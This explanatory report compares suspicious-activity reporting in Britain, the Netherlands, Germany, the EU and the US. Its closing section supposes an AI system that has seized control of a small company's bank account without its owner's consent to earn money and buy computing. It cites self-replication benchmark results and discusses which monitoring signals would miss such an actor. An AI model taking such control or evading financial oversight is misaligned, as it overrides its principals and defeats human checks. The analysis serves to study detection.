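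Consent covers only the future transaction that the firm has described, not payments it has already made. It gives the firm a defence if the money turns out to be criminal, but it isn't a finding that the money is clean or advice on whether to keep the customer.

Investigators usually use the delay to apply for an account freezing order, which a magistrates' court can make on reasonable suspicion, before anyone is charged with a crime. Agencies favour them because they are quick and cheap and require less evidence than the alternatives, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. These orders account for 70% of the value that agencies seize or freeze under forfeiture powers, according to Kingsley Napley's *Proceeds of Crime Spring 2026* (2026).

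After obtaining a freezing order, agencies must take a separate step to forfeit the money, and the account holder may not be a suspect. Clare and Clifford (2026) report in *POCA Advisory Issue 3* that in September 2026 the National Crime Agency won a four-month extension of a freezing order in a case against football's Premier League. The League had received about £10 million under a licence agreement with Sorare, a fantasy football company that prosecutors accuse of gambling offences.

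### How often the unit refuses

In 2023-24, the UKFIU initially refused 2,881 of 57,081 DAMLs, or 5%. It expressly granted another 10,419, or 18%. The remaining 77% presumably include requests for which the seven-day period expired and others that the unit closed as incomplete or unnecessary.

Some of the other 95% of requests may also have looked suspicious. Under older guidance in the National Crime Agency's *SARs regime good practice FAQ*, the agency should in most cases refuse a request only when a criminal investigation aimed at restraining the money is under way or likely to follow. A very suspicious request might therefore go through because no police force had an investigator available.

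Refusals rose by 44%, from 1,995 in 2022-23 to 2,881, which the agency attributed partly to better reports from firms. But it later granted 906 of those requests, compared with 72 the year before, so lasting refusals rose only from 1,923 to 1,975. Nearly all of the increase in initial refusals came from cases in which police used the moratorium to investigate for longer and the unit then let the payment go ahead.

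Authorities can still stop suspects from getting the money after the unit grants a request. Of the £240.1 million that authorities denied to suspects through DAMLs in 2023-24, £49.7 million came from requests the unit had granted. Officials use "denied" for money that agencies freeze, restrain, seize or forfeit. In one case from the 2026 booklet, several firms reported customers who were claiming fraudulent refunds on transport tickets. The unit granted one firm's request so that the firm could retain the funds, and the police then obtained freezing orders on the accounts.

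### The record £382.6 million

Results improved sharply in the following year, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) and CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026):

| DAMLs | 2022-23 | 2023-24 | 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 74,431 | 57,081 | 57,666 |
| Average days to decide | 3.11 | 3.11 | 2.8 |
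| Freezing orders, restraints and forfeitures | 1,639 | 1,785 | 2,048 |
| Value denied to suspects | £272.6m | £240.1m | £382.6m |

The fall in requests after 2022-23 followed a higher threshold for asking consent.

A single DAML accounted for more than £103 million of the record total, which weakens the Insolvency Practitioners Association's argument that the total proves the quality of reports matters more than their number. Without that case, the total would have been about £280 million, up 16% on 2023-24 instead of 59%, and less than the £305.7 million of 2021-22. The average order would have been worth about £137,000, almost the same as the year before. The 15% rise in the number of orders is a steadier improvement.

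A few large cases account for much of the money even in ordinary years. In 2023-24, the agency listed 1,797 refused requests that led to action against assets. Half the money came from the 54 cases worth more than £500,000 each, and the other 1,743 averaged about £52,000.

DAMLs are also better evidence than American SARs of whether a report started a case. Of the 2,881 requests that the UKFIU initially refused in 2023-24, 1,804 concerned people or companies that it did not know to be under investigation. In 976 of these cases, agencies later denied suspects about £121 million. Granted requests with no known investigation added £32 million. The two sums make up 64% of the year's total.

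An agency may have had an investigation that the UKFIU didn't know about, so the true share could be lower. Police inquiries can also prompt a DAML request. In a live kidnapping case, investigators asked a firm for financial information about the victim and the suspected kidnapper, and the firm responded by filing a request about more than £200,000 due to go to the suspect's account. The UKFIU refused the request, and the police froze the money. Still, in most DAML cases where the authorities recovered money, a firm seems to have noticed it first.

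### What consent misses

A DAML can stop only money the firm still holds, which is often the balance left when a bank stops serving a customer. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Reporter Booklet* (2025) describes ten cases involving a DAML, and in all ten the firm was asking to pay out or return an account balance. In one, a newly formed company had received far more than its expected turnover and transferred money out to many individuals. The police forfeited over £100,000 that was left in the account, but the payments to those individuals had already gone out.

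Cryptocurrency exchanges rarely use the procedure. According to the National Crime Agency, they filed 14,153 SARs in 2024-25 but only 107 DAMLs, fewer than one for every hundred SARs. Their customers can often withdraw funds within minutes, so there may be nothing left to hold by the time staff become suspicious.

The procedure also inconveniences many people whose money the authorities never freeze. In 2024-25, firms made about 28 requests for every order. A customer whose payment is delayed may get no explanation, because the firm mustn't reveal anything that could prejudice an investigation. The Home Office (2023) acknowledged that many DAMLs offer no opportunity to seize assets but still take up investigators' time.

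### How much SARs of all kinds contribute

Government analysts estimated the contribution of ordinary SARs as well as DAMLs using the Joint Asset Recovery Database, where agencies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland record the assets they freeze and recover. Investigators can tick a box to show that a SAR helped. According to the Home Office's *Economic Crime Plan 2* (2025), a progress report on the government's strategy, SARs helped deny suspects £230.4 million in 2022-23, or 36% of the total.

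That is less than the £272.6 million the UKFIU attributes to DAMLs in the same year, even though DAMLs are only one kind of SAR. The analysts counted only action under the Proceeds of Crime Act, such as restraint orders, freezing orders and cash seizures. The UKFIU asks agencies what they did after a DAML, and its total also includes amounts denied to suspects under other police powers and powers specific to an agency or regulator. Because the totals cover different actions, subtracting one from the other can't show how much ordinary SARs contributed.

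The Home Office considers the £230.4 million a minimum. Investigators may receive intelligence without learning that it came from a SAR, forget about the SAR by the time they freeze the assets, or be unsure when to tick the box. American agencies described the same problems to GAO. But a tick also doesn't show whether the SAR revealed a hidden account or only confirmed an address. If an investigator ticks the box for a £5 million seizure, the whole £5 million counts as assisted. The total may therefore miss many cases in which SARs helped and still overstate how much money the authorities would have lost without them.

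SARs had a smaller recorded role later in the process. They assisted in £51.6 million of confiscation and forfeiture orders that year, 18% of the total. Some confiscation orders come years after the first freeze, and by then people may have forgotten the SAR. Money that agencies freeze because of a SAR may also be harder to link to a crime in court. The analysts identified at least 73 convictions that SARs assisted, but they inferred these from confiscation orders, so they missed anyone convicted without a confiscation order.

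The amounts are small compared with the proceeds of crime. Clare and Clifford cite a Home Office estimate that crime in England and Wales generated at least £21.9 billion in the year to March 2024. Authorities in England, Wales and Northern Ireland recovered £243.3 million that year, about 1% as much, from all cases, whether or not they began with a suspicious activity report.

The amounts recovered also don't reflect the other benefits of reports. In one case from the 2026 booklet, a firm noticed that many customers were using the same device. Police traced a network of people who had lent out their accounts, arrested the recruiter and an associate, and sent warning notices to more than 40 others, but restrained only a little over £5,000.

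More staff would probably find more such cases. In 2024-25, a levy on regulated firms paid for 22 people in regional crime units to analyse and investigate SARs. HM Treasury credits them with 41 arrests, 11 convictions and more than £3 million in recovered assets, though it doesn't estimate how many of these cases other officers would have found anyway.

### The Dutch filter

FIU-the Netherlands gives the police and other investigators only the transactions it declares suspicious, so a Dutch detective can't browse the rest the way an American agent can.

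The transactions that the Dutch financial intelligence unit declared suspicious in 2025 were equivalent to 3.0% of that year's reports, down from 3.4% in 2024. The 2025 figure rises to 7.5% without the automatic threshold reports. It is about 6% if the comparison instead leaves out reports with no Dutch link, many of which are more useful to foreign police.

None of these is a true success rate, because the unit can also release reports from earlier years when new information arrives. Suppose a Dutch bank had reported the furniture importer in March, and the police identified one of its fourteen senders as a fraudster in November. The unit could then declare the old payments suspicious. The filter therefore keeps some of the long-term value that defenders of the American database claim for it.

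The Dutch system also protects privacy better. Most people in Dutch reports never appear in a file that the police can open, which reduces the opportunity for the misuse that Anthony describes in America. But the police depend on the unit to connect reports to their investigations. If its staff don't know that a detective is interested in the importer, or have too many other reports to check, she may never learn that a report exists.

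### Germany's backlog

Central filtering can fail, as it did in Germany. In 2017 the government moved its intelligence unit from the federal criminal police to the customs service and gave it the job of analysing reports before passing on the important ones. The number of reports then grew much faster than the unit could handle. It received about 337,000 in 2022, up from 7,312 in 2008, and by the end of 2022 more than 100,000 were waiting to be processed.

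American agencies can search SARs that FinCEN has never read, but German prosecutors could be unable to see a report they needed while it waited in the unit's queue. The delay also made it harder to intercept the money, since a launderer can empty an account long before an analyst reads the report.

The unit had already begun to select reports by risk, concentrating on priority crimes and leaving other reports in its data pool. Critics questioned whether the law allowed this, because a report the unit set aside might contain evidence of a crime. Germany changed the law in November 2023 to give risk-based selection a firmer legal basis. The unit now uses software to pick out reports that need closer analysis and can keep the rest for later matching. The number of reports also fell, to about 266,000 in 2024.

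The change makes the old backlog figure less useful. An unanalysed report used to count as unfinished work, but now the unit may have set it aside deliberately. A smaller queue might mean that staff are working faster, or only that software has assigned more reports a low priority. To judge the new system, the unit would need to check a random sample of the reports it sets aside to see how many deserved a closer look.

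### What changes in the EU in 2027

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) began work in Frankfurt in July 2025, and a single EU rulebook will apply directly to most regulated firms from 10 July 2027. National financial intelligence units will still receive the reports and decide what to do with them. AMLA will coordinate their work and write common standards.

Under the rulebook, firms throughout the EU will have to report suspicions whatever the amount, including suspicions about attempted transactions, so Dutch firms will have to decide for themselves whether something is suspicious. AMLA is also responsible for a common reporting format. According to AMLP Forum, it has consulted on draft standards for reports and for the transaction records that firms send with them. If banks in Milan and Amsterdam fill in the same fields, software can match their customers more easily.

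The rules also add a shorter version of the British delay. A firm that suspects a transaction must generally hold it, report it and wait for instructions. If the intelligence unit does not object within three working days, the firm may go ahead after assessing the risk. The British notice period is more than twice as long, but the UKFIU responds in 2.8 days on average, so three days may be enough for a well-staffed unit. A unit with a queue like Germany's in 2022 would miss most of its chances to object in time.

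AMLA should also improve sharing. It runs the network through which EU intelligence units exchange reports, and it can organise joint analyses of cross-border cases. AMLP Forum reports that AMLA planned to coordinate the first one by the end of 2026. Suppose the importer's fourteen senders banked in six EU countries. Each national unit might have one unremarkable report about a payment of a few thousand euros, and only a joint analysis would show that all the money went to the same company.

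Common rules won't make national totals fully comparable straight away. A shared form does not by itself settle how banks should group payments into reports. Countries also differ in what they do with reports after receiving them. One unit might count a report as used when it sends the report to the police, and another only when prosecutors open a case.

### Whether these systems work better than the American one

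The British consent system seems to lead to far more frozen money per report than the American database. In 2023-24, British authorities denied suspects about £4,200 for each DAML. American SAR review teams seized about $128 million a year, or roughly $27 for each SAR filed. Averaged over all British SARs, including ordinary ones, the British total is still about £275 per report.

But the American figure covers only the review teams' seizures and leaves out most of what the FBI, Homeland Security and other agencies recovered with help from SARs. The British figure includes money that courts may later release. Firms also file DAMLs when they still hold the suspect money, while many SARs describe money that left months earlier. A DAML would therefore lead to more freezes than an ordinary SAR even if British investigators were no better than American ones.

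Requiring consent probably helps when the money hasn't been paid out yet. The £121 million from refused requests with no known investigation is the best evidence, because if firms hadn't needed to request a DAML, they could have paid out much of it before anyone intervened. American banks can phone law enforcement about an urgent case and may refuse a payment themselves, but filing a SAR doesn't oblige them to wait for an answer.

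Adopting the British system in America would require a lot more staff. If filers asked for consent in one in fifteen American SARs, as they do in Britain, FinCEN would receive about 320,000 requests a year, more than five times as many as the UKFIU. Each request would need a decision within days, and each refusal would need an investigator ready to go to court.

The evidence for central filtering is weaker. No Dutch or German figure shows how many useful reports the filter holds back, and the American database has no equivalent of a report that the unit declares suspicious. A filter saves investigators from reading weak reports, but an American agent who searches for a particular suspect doesn't have to read them either. The clearest advantage of filtering is privacy, but it can delay reports when the unit has too few people, as Germany's queue shows.

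## Whether fewer reports would serve better

Britain, the Netherlands and Germany sort reports after firms have filed them, whereas American reformers want firms to file fewer. They argue that if banks stopped reporting honest customers, bank analysts could look into serious crime and investigators would receive fewer weak reports. The US Treasury now largely agrees. In a press release from FinCEN (2025), John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible for financial intelligence, said SARs should give law enforcement useful information without "overwhelming the system with noise".

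Filing fewer reports would save banks some time, but it's less clear that it would save investigators any. Several law enforcement officials told GAO in its 2020 review that the volume of SARs did not worry them much, because they search the database electronically. The teams that read through each month's new filings would benefit more.

The main objection to fewer reports is the defenders' point that nobody knows in advance which report will matter. Suppose the $38,000 that went to the Ohio furniture importer had gone instead to five accounts at five banks, $7,600 to each. Today each bank would have to file a report if the payments looked suspicious. If the threshold were $10,000, none would have to, and an investigator who later searched for one of the account holders might find nothing.

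That is a good reason to be careful about what to cut, but it doesn't show that every report is worth filing. Some kinds of report are useful more often than others. SARs, for instance, were about five times as likely as CTRs to name someone the FBI was investigating. In a June 2026 letter, two chairmen at the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked FinCEN to tell banks which SARs it does not need, and to narrow the filing duty for kinds of transaction that rarely lead to action. FinCEN would struggle to identify those reports with much confidence, because most agencies don't record which reports helped them.

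### The four answers of October 2025

On 9 October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four regulators of banks and credit unions published answers to four questions about SARs. The answers did not change the law, but they made clear that several things many firms did routinely were optional.

Under the first answer, a cash deposit near the $10,000 limit for CTRs does not require a SAR unless the firm has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid a CTR. If a baker deposits his weekend takings of $9,600 every Monday, the amount alone is no reason to report him. But if he arrives with $10,400, asks the teller about the limit and takes $800 back, the bank should file a SAR.

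The next two answers concern continuing activity. FinCEN repeated them, along with the point about cash, in its April 2026 guidance. In October 2000, FinCEN had suggested "as a general rule of thumb" that firms report continuing activity at least every 90 days, and people came to read this as a duty to re-examine each reported customer. The agencies said that neither a separate review nor the 90-day timetable is mandatory. A bank can instead file further reports under the normal deadlines. If it keeps to the timetable, it files three or four reports in the first year on a customer whose behaviour doesn't change.

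Finally, banks do not have to document a decision not to file. FinCEN had encouraged them to do so since 2006, and the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2025) calls this a reversal of long-standing guidance. If a bank keeps a record, a short statement is usually enough.

This last answer bears most directly on defensive filing, because it makes closing an alert less work. An analyst who believes the dentist's story about the motorcycle can now close the alert without writing a report or an explanation. But a written explanation also protects the bank. Without one, the bank has only the analyst's memory to rely on if an examiner asks about the dentist two years later. The consultancy KPMG also noted soon after the answers came out that regulators had not yet updated the manual their examiners use. A cautious bank will probably keep writing explanations.

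### Whether banks have filed less since

No published figure yet shows a fall in filings. According to Forvis Mazars, firms filed a record number of SARs in calendar 2025. But less than three months of that year came after the answers, and banks need time to change their procedures and software. According to Thomson Reuters, filings held steady through the year at roughly 300,000 a month. FinCEN does not seem to have published a total for any part of 2026.

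The guidance on continuing reports may never have much effect on the public count. Jim Richards, the former Wells Fargo official who explained the gap between the two American totals, told Thomson Reuters that the guidance "won't change the reported numbers" because the public count never included those reports. If he is right, any effect should appear in FinCEN's higher fiscal-year count.

Fiscal 2025 ended nine days before the agencies published their answers, so the fiscal 2026 total should allow a fairly clean before-and-after comparison. The change to continuing reports alone could not lower the total very far, because by Richards's account those reports make up at most the gap between the two counts, or about 15% of the higher count.

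The answer about cash could affect many reports, since 278,358 of the SARs that banks filed in 2018, or 28%, potentially involved structuring, according to FinCEN's analysis for GAO. Nobody has published how many of those were filed solely because of the amount. If banks file fewer such reports, rising fraud could hide the drop by adding new ones.

### The rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026

The October answers can only clarify existing rules for banks, but in April 2026 FinCEN proposed changing the rules. Banks and most other firms that file SARs must run an anti-money-laundering programme, which includes internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer and staff training. According to the proposal (FinCEN 2026), the agency asked for ideas on rewriting these requirements in 2020, received 111 comments, and in 2024 proposed a version that would have required a formal risk assessment.

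Under the new version, regulators would judge programmes by how well they work and give less weight to technical compliance. According to a summary from FinCEN (2026), firms could move staff from low-risk customers to high-risk ones, and programmes should provide "the most highly useful information about the most serious threats". The proposal also encourages firms to adopt new tools, including AI. The House chairmen welcomed this, and complained that regulators had made banks run old processes alongside new ones, which removes much of the saving.

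The proposal's biggest change for banks is to limit when FinCEN would punish them. It separates setting up a programme from carrying it out. According to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs Designed to Fight* (2026), once a bank has set up a proper programme, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action only over a "significant or systemic" failure to implement it. Banking regulators would have to consult FinCEN before taking major action of their own. FinCEN also wants to stop examiners and auditors from substituting their "subjective judgment" for the bank's.

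Whether this would reduce defensive filing depends on what banks fear. GAO's 2020 figures suggest that formal punishment was already rare. From fiscal 2015 to 2018, three federal banking agencies took 123 formal enforcement actions related to the Bank Secrecy Act, after fewer than 1% of their examinations. Most involved weaknesses in a bank's whole programme, which might well meet the new standard anyway. But examiners cited about 23% of banks each year for some violation. Many of these violations were technical, such as an occasional late CTR or an incomplete SAR.

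So the new standard would rule out few of the formal actions that regulators have taken. Banks face everyday criticism from examiners far more often, and the proposal addresses that less directly. Gibson Dunn points out that the actions requiring notice to FinCEN do not include examiners' observations, suggestions and informal comments. An analyst would still have some reason to report the dentist, because doing so could avoid an awkward question at the next examination.

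Large fines have also continued while the proposal is pending. Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion in October 2026 (Meizlish, 2026, *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine for Illicit Finance*). Compliance officers may be influenced more by that fine than by a promise of leniency for small mistakes.

The rule is not yet final. The comment period closed on 9 June, and the consultancy BDO (2026) still listed it as a proposal in August. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking agencies in April, proposed a matching rule in July. Morrison Foerster described all of these as proposals in late October. As drafted, the rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues it, according to K2 Integrity (2026), so even a rule issued in December 2026 would not bind banks until December 2027.

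### The worry about weaker supervision

Some of the criticism comes from people who advise banks. In Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain't Exactly Clear* (2026), Brett Goodnack agrees that supervision has become too concerned with paperwork, but he thinks FinCEN's proposal replaces rigid rules with vague ones. The proposal relies on terms such as "effective" and "significant or systemic failure", and FinCEN asks the public whether these terms need more explanation.

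His more serious point is that if regulators can take major action only when a failure is significant or systemic, they may have to wait until the damage is done. Compliance programmes rarely collapse all at once. A bank might leave two posts unfilled, then a backlog of alerts builds up, then staff stop passing difficult cases to their managers, and each problem looks minor on its own.

TD Bank's penalty in 2024 followed years of weak monitoring, which supports his account of how programmes fail. Under the proposed rule, examiners could still comment on an unfilled post, but a bank can ignore a comment more easily than a formal order. How much supervision would weaken therefore depends on how early regulators call a pattern systemic, which the proposal leaves largely open.

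Goodnack also doubts that banks can be responsible for outcomes. A bank controls the quality of its monitoring and reports, but not whether a detective reads a SAR or a prosecutor takes the case.

### What higher thresholds would remove

House Republicans, by contrast, complain that the proposal does too little. The chairmen, French Hill and Warren Davidson, wrote that they were "deeply disappointed" that FinCEN had left the filing thresholds unchanged. Earlier in the year, their committee had advanced the Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act, which would raise the thresholds and index them to inflation. The $5,000 threshold for SARs dates from 1996 and, adjusted for inflation, would have been about $8,000 by December 2018.

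FinCEN has estimated what higher thresholds would have done to banks' filings in 2018, when banks filed about 975,000 SARs and nearly 14 million CTRs:

| Change in threshold | Fall in banks' reports | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| SARs: $5,000 to $10,000 | 21% | 205,000 |
| CTRs: $10,000 to $20,000 | 65% | 9 million |
| CTRs: $10,000 to $30,000 | 81% | 11 million |
| CTRs: $10,000 to $61,276 (the 1970 limit adjusted for inflation) | 94% | 13 million |

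The real fall in SARs could be smaller, because banks can still file below the threshold. In 2018 banks filed more than 44,000 SARs about amounts below $5,000, most of which they had no duty to report. But a higher CTR threshold might also remove some SARs. If banks only had to report cash above $20,000, customers would not need to split a $15,000 deposit to avoid a report, so fewer would structure their deposits.

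Officials from six federal law enforcement agencies told GAO that with fewer CTRs, they would have fewer ways to connect people with transactions and to find accomplices and assets. They said criminals could also launder larger sums in cash without triggering a report. Some officials argued that the $10,000 limit has become more useful over time, because most customers now pay electronically and a large cash deposit stands out more.

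Some officials were concerned about raising the threshold for filing SARs. Officials from two agencies said they routinely run their targets' names through the database, so fewer reports would mean fewer matches. Officials also said that the type of activity can matter more than the amount, especially in human trafficking and terrorist financing. However, one official said he typically searches only for SARs above the current threshold, so a higher threshold might not affect him.

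Nearly all the reports in FinCEN's study of human smuggling came from money services businesses, which have a $2,000 threshold, and the median amount was $3,560. If Congress doubled that threshold to $4,000, roughly half of those reports or more would become voluntary. FinCEN's 21% estimate leaves out money services businesses, so it doesn't include this loss.

In GAO's survey, an estimated 47% of investigators, analysts and prosecutors said they could not get the information in BSA reports from any other source. But the question covered BSA reports in general. Neither FinCEN nor GAO examined whether SARs between $5,000 and $10,000 are less useful than larger ones, which is what Congress most needs to know. FinCEN could start by using its own records to compare how often investigators open reports above and below $10,000.

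### How much time banks would save

Higher thresholds would also free fewer staff than the number of reports suggests. At the 11 banks GAO studied, SARs made up an average of 25% of the direct cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, and CTRs 3%. If costs fell in proportion to reports, doubling both thresholds would save:

0.25 × 0.21 + 0.03 × 0.65 ≈ 0.07

That is about 7% of compliance costs, and it is probably an overestimate. The cost of SARs includes investigating alerts, and banks would still have to investigate much of the activity below the new threshold. Three of the six industry associations that GAO interviewed did not expect a higher SAR threshold to save banks much. One reason they gave was that banks might keep filing reports below the threshold because there is no risk in doing so.

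Raising the CTR threshold would remove far more reports than raising the SAR threshold, but many banks already produce CTRs automatically, so small banks without such systems would benefit most. Changing how banks handle alerts would give analysts more time for serious crime than changing either threshold.

### Britain's higher threshold for consent

Britain has tried something similar with requests for consent, known as DAMLs. In January 2023 it raised the amount below which banks and payment firms can operate an account without asking, from £250 to £1,000. Requests fell by 23% in the following financial year. In the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report* (2024), the head of the UKFIU wrote that the change had "no marked impact" on the value of assets denied to suspects.

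That value fell by 12%, but the threshold can explain very little of the decline. Firms made 17,350 fewer requests. If each missing request had concerned the full £1,000 and the authorities had frozen all of it, the loss would have been about £17 million, roughly half the actual fall. If they had refused only 5% of those requests, as they did with requests that year, the loss would have been less than £1 million. The fall came from large cases. Refused requests worth between £5 million and £10 million led to action against £59.6 million in 2022-23 and only £12.7 million a year later. The number of successful cases below £500,000 rose from 1,592 to 1,743.

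So Britain seems to have dropped thousands of requests at almost no cost in recovered money. It is harder to show that officials used the saved time to do better work. The UKFIU decided requests no faster than before, and nearly all the extra refusals were temporary.

The result applies only partly to American SARs. A DAML's main purpose is to stop a particular payment, so a request about £600 can protect at most £600, while a SAR about $6,000 can lead an investigator to a hidden account that holds far more. Dropping a DAML also means an official has one less decision to make, whereas a SAR can sit in FinCEN's database without taking up anyone's time.

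Britain also kept the information, because a firm that no longer needs consent for a small payment must still report its suspicion in an ordinary SAR. The total number of British SARs rose slightly, from 859,905 to 872,048. A higher American threshold would remove the duty to report sums below it. The British experience therefore supports dropping urgent procedures for small sums, but provides little evidence about whether investigators could manage without the reports.

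A closer American equivalent would be to keep the report but shorten it. Five of the six industry associations told GAO they wanted a shorter narrative for SARs about structuring, since the nature of the offence is already clear. Officials from three of the four law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said these narratives might not need as much detail as others, provided banks still passed on useful observations, such as how the customer behaved at the counter. An official from the fourth wanted as much detail as possible, because the SAR might be the only financial intelligence available. Shorter reports would keep names and accounts searchable, but banks could end up filing more of them because each would take less work.

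## Whether bank monitoring would flag an account run by an AI system

Changing thresholds or forms makes no difference if a bank never becomes suspicious of a customer, and an AI-controlled actor might be such a customer. Suppose an AI system has gained control of a small design company that banks in Ohio. The system sells logos and product drawings online and spends the fees on cloud computing. Neither the company's owner nor the system's developer chose any of this.

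*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a concept paper, describes AI systems that would earn money online, pay for their own computing and copy themselves to other cloud platforms.

Because an AI system isn't a legal person, it needs an account in the name of a person or company. The bank could therefore notice something wrong either when it checks a new customer's identity or when its monitoring software examines the payments.

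### What monitoring compares

The software can compare the design company's payments with:

- fixed rules, such as an alert for any account that receives more than a set amount of cash in a week;
- what the customer told the bank, so that a company that expected $4,000 a month from local clients stands out if it receives $60,000 from abroad;
- the payments of similar customers, in this case other small design companies;
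- known patterns of crime, such as many strangers paying the furniture importer just before it emptied its account.

People write the fixed rules. For the other comparisons, banks increasingly use machine-learning models, which either learn from past cases or pick out accounts that differ from the rest. Some designs combine the two. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) proposes a model that runs in periodic batches and takes its input from an older, rule-based system. Its designers see little need for instant results because banks have weeks to file a report.

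All of these methods examine an account holder and a list of payments. The bank may also record which device the customer used and where she logged in, but none of this reveals who or what decided to make a payment. If the password is right, a transfer looks much the same whether the owner or her software entered it.

A payment made with nobody at the keyboard is not suspicious either. As the law firm Fenwick points out in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, customers have long used autopay for recurring bills. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, differ because they also decide what to buy and when.

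### How well the models perform

A model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB detected 80% of suspicious cases and reduced manual reviews by 51%, according to a 2020 study described in *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of monitoring technology. This is one of the few published results from a real bank. The suspicious cases were presumably those that the bank's own staff had identified. If so, the 80% measures how well the model reproduced their judgement and excludes any launderers they missed.

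Most researchers can't get real bank records, so they test their models on synthetic data, where they know which payments are laundering. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) reports a model that raised 72 alerts, 64 of them correct. Eight false alarms in 72 alerts is very few by the standards of bank monitoring.

But the model also missed nearly all the laundering. Its average precision, which measures how accurate a model's alerts remain as it tries to catch more of the laundering, was 0.047 out of 1. If the 64 correct alerts had covered even a tenth of the laundering payments, the score would have been at least 0.07, so they covered at most about 6%. A model can keep its false alarms low by flagging only the most obvious cases, so the false-alarm figure and the share of laundering caught mean little separately. According to the paper, its figures would not carry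 over to a real payment platform.

Other models examine the links between accounts. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) tested one on synthetic networks in which launderers had spread money over many accounts. In all but one of the patterns tested, around 70% of the accounts the model flagged were laundering money. More than half of the alerts from two older methods were false.

These tests all cover kinds of laundering that people already do. A model trained on past cases needs examples, and banks have no collection of accounts that they know an AI system controlled. Such a model would flag the design company only if its payments happened to resemble human crime. A model that looks for unusual accounts doesn't need examples, but it would miss the company if its payments looked ordinary.

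### Whether AI systems can obtain money and accounts

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured some of the skills an AI-controlled actor would need. Its benchmark, *RepliBench*, has 20 types of task related to whether an AI system could copy itself and survive without human help. The institute ran the tasks in a closed environment with simulated payment processors and cloud providers.

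In the first results, from spring 2025, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 types. The models had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, and they handled cryptocurrency payments well. But every model failed a simple version of the identity check that banks run on new customers. The institute concluded that the models would struggle to access the traditional financial system without a person's help. It also expected models to do substantially better on the identity check, because image generators had improved since the test.

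Scores on the benchmark as a whole rose quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. Models did best on tasks about obtaining money and computing power, and worse on copying themselves and keeping access to the machines. The institute cautions that the tasks are simpler than their real equivalents and that success in the test doesn't guarantee success outside it.

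Those results are more than a year old, and AI systems have since become much better at paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. The best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began in October 2025, and on 16% eight months later, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. By November 2026 the figure was 41.3%, achieved by the model described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

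The index measures the quality of the work, not whether an AI system could find clients, but it suggests that earning money is no longer the main obstacle. Opening an account may still be an obstacle. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reports in *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes* that criminals already use AI-generated faces and documents to get past identity checks, and that banks are responding with stronger checks and software that recognises fakes. Authorities in one country called this a "technological arms race", and no published figure shows which side is ahead.

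The identity check matters less if an AI system has access to an existing customer's account, because the bank has already identified that customer. More software now gives AI systems such access. The AI Security Institute studied over 1,000 publicly listed connectors between AI systems and financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new connectors let an AI system make transfers and trades as well as read data.

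### Why the account might stand out

An AI system can work day and night on many jobs at once, so its income could soon exceed what a one-person company could earn. The 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index are worth $144,000, or $600 each on average. If the design company completed 41.3% of them in a month, it would earn about $59,000, roughly fifteen times the $4,000 it had told the bank to expect. The company would no longer match its own profile or resemble other small design companies, and either difference could raise an alert.

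An AI system that ran several linked accounts would give the bank more to notice. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* lists warning signs from FinCEN's June 2026 guidance, including logins to one account from places far apart and accounts that share identifying details. FATF adds money that leaves as soon as it arrives and the use of one device by several supposedly separate people. Such device sharing exposed the British network of borrowed accounts. Checks for these signs would also work on accounts controlled by one AI system, even if nobody at the bank had considered that possibility.

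If the AI system had invented the company, the bank might also discover that the business didn't exist. FATF describes a bank whose monitoring flagged a company for the size, number and timing of its payments. The bank asked for photographs of the premises. Its forgery-detection software found that the background closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer, and the bank concluded that the business was probably fictitious.

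Theft would also make discovery more likely, because victims complain. A bank that hears from them has a reason to examine the account even if its software raised no alert.

### Why it might look ordinary

The design company in the example, however, is a real business. A client pays $600 for a set of drawings, and the company spends the money on computing, as thousands of small technology and design businesses do. Banks monitor accounts to find the proceeds of crime, and there are none here. The worry is that the owner didn't choose what her company is doing, and a bank can't tell that from a list of payments.

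Purchases by AI agents are also becoming common. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots, which can browse the web, send emails and buy things for their users, became available on a $20 monthly subscription in December 2026, down from $100 a month. OpenAI also extended them to the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

A sudden increase in payments made by software can be innocent. Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in its first six weeks, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Shopping is its most common use, and the average purchase is over $200. Spending in the first week exceeded expectations by so much that Meta had to ask Stripe, its payment processor, to raise credit limits.

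According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse asks for the user's approval before it makes a purchase and can pay with a single-use card number. The approval is the best evidence that the user wanted the purchase, but Meta has it and the bank does not. If an agent bought something without approval, the company that runs it would be better able than the bank to discover that.

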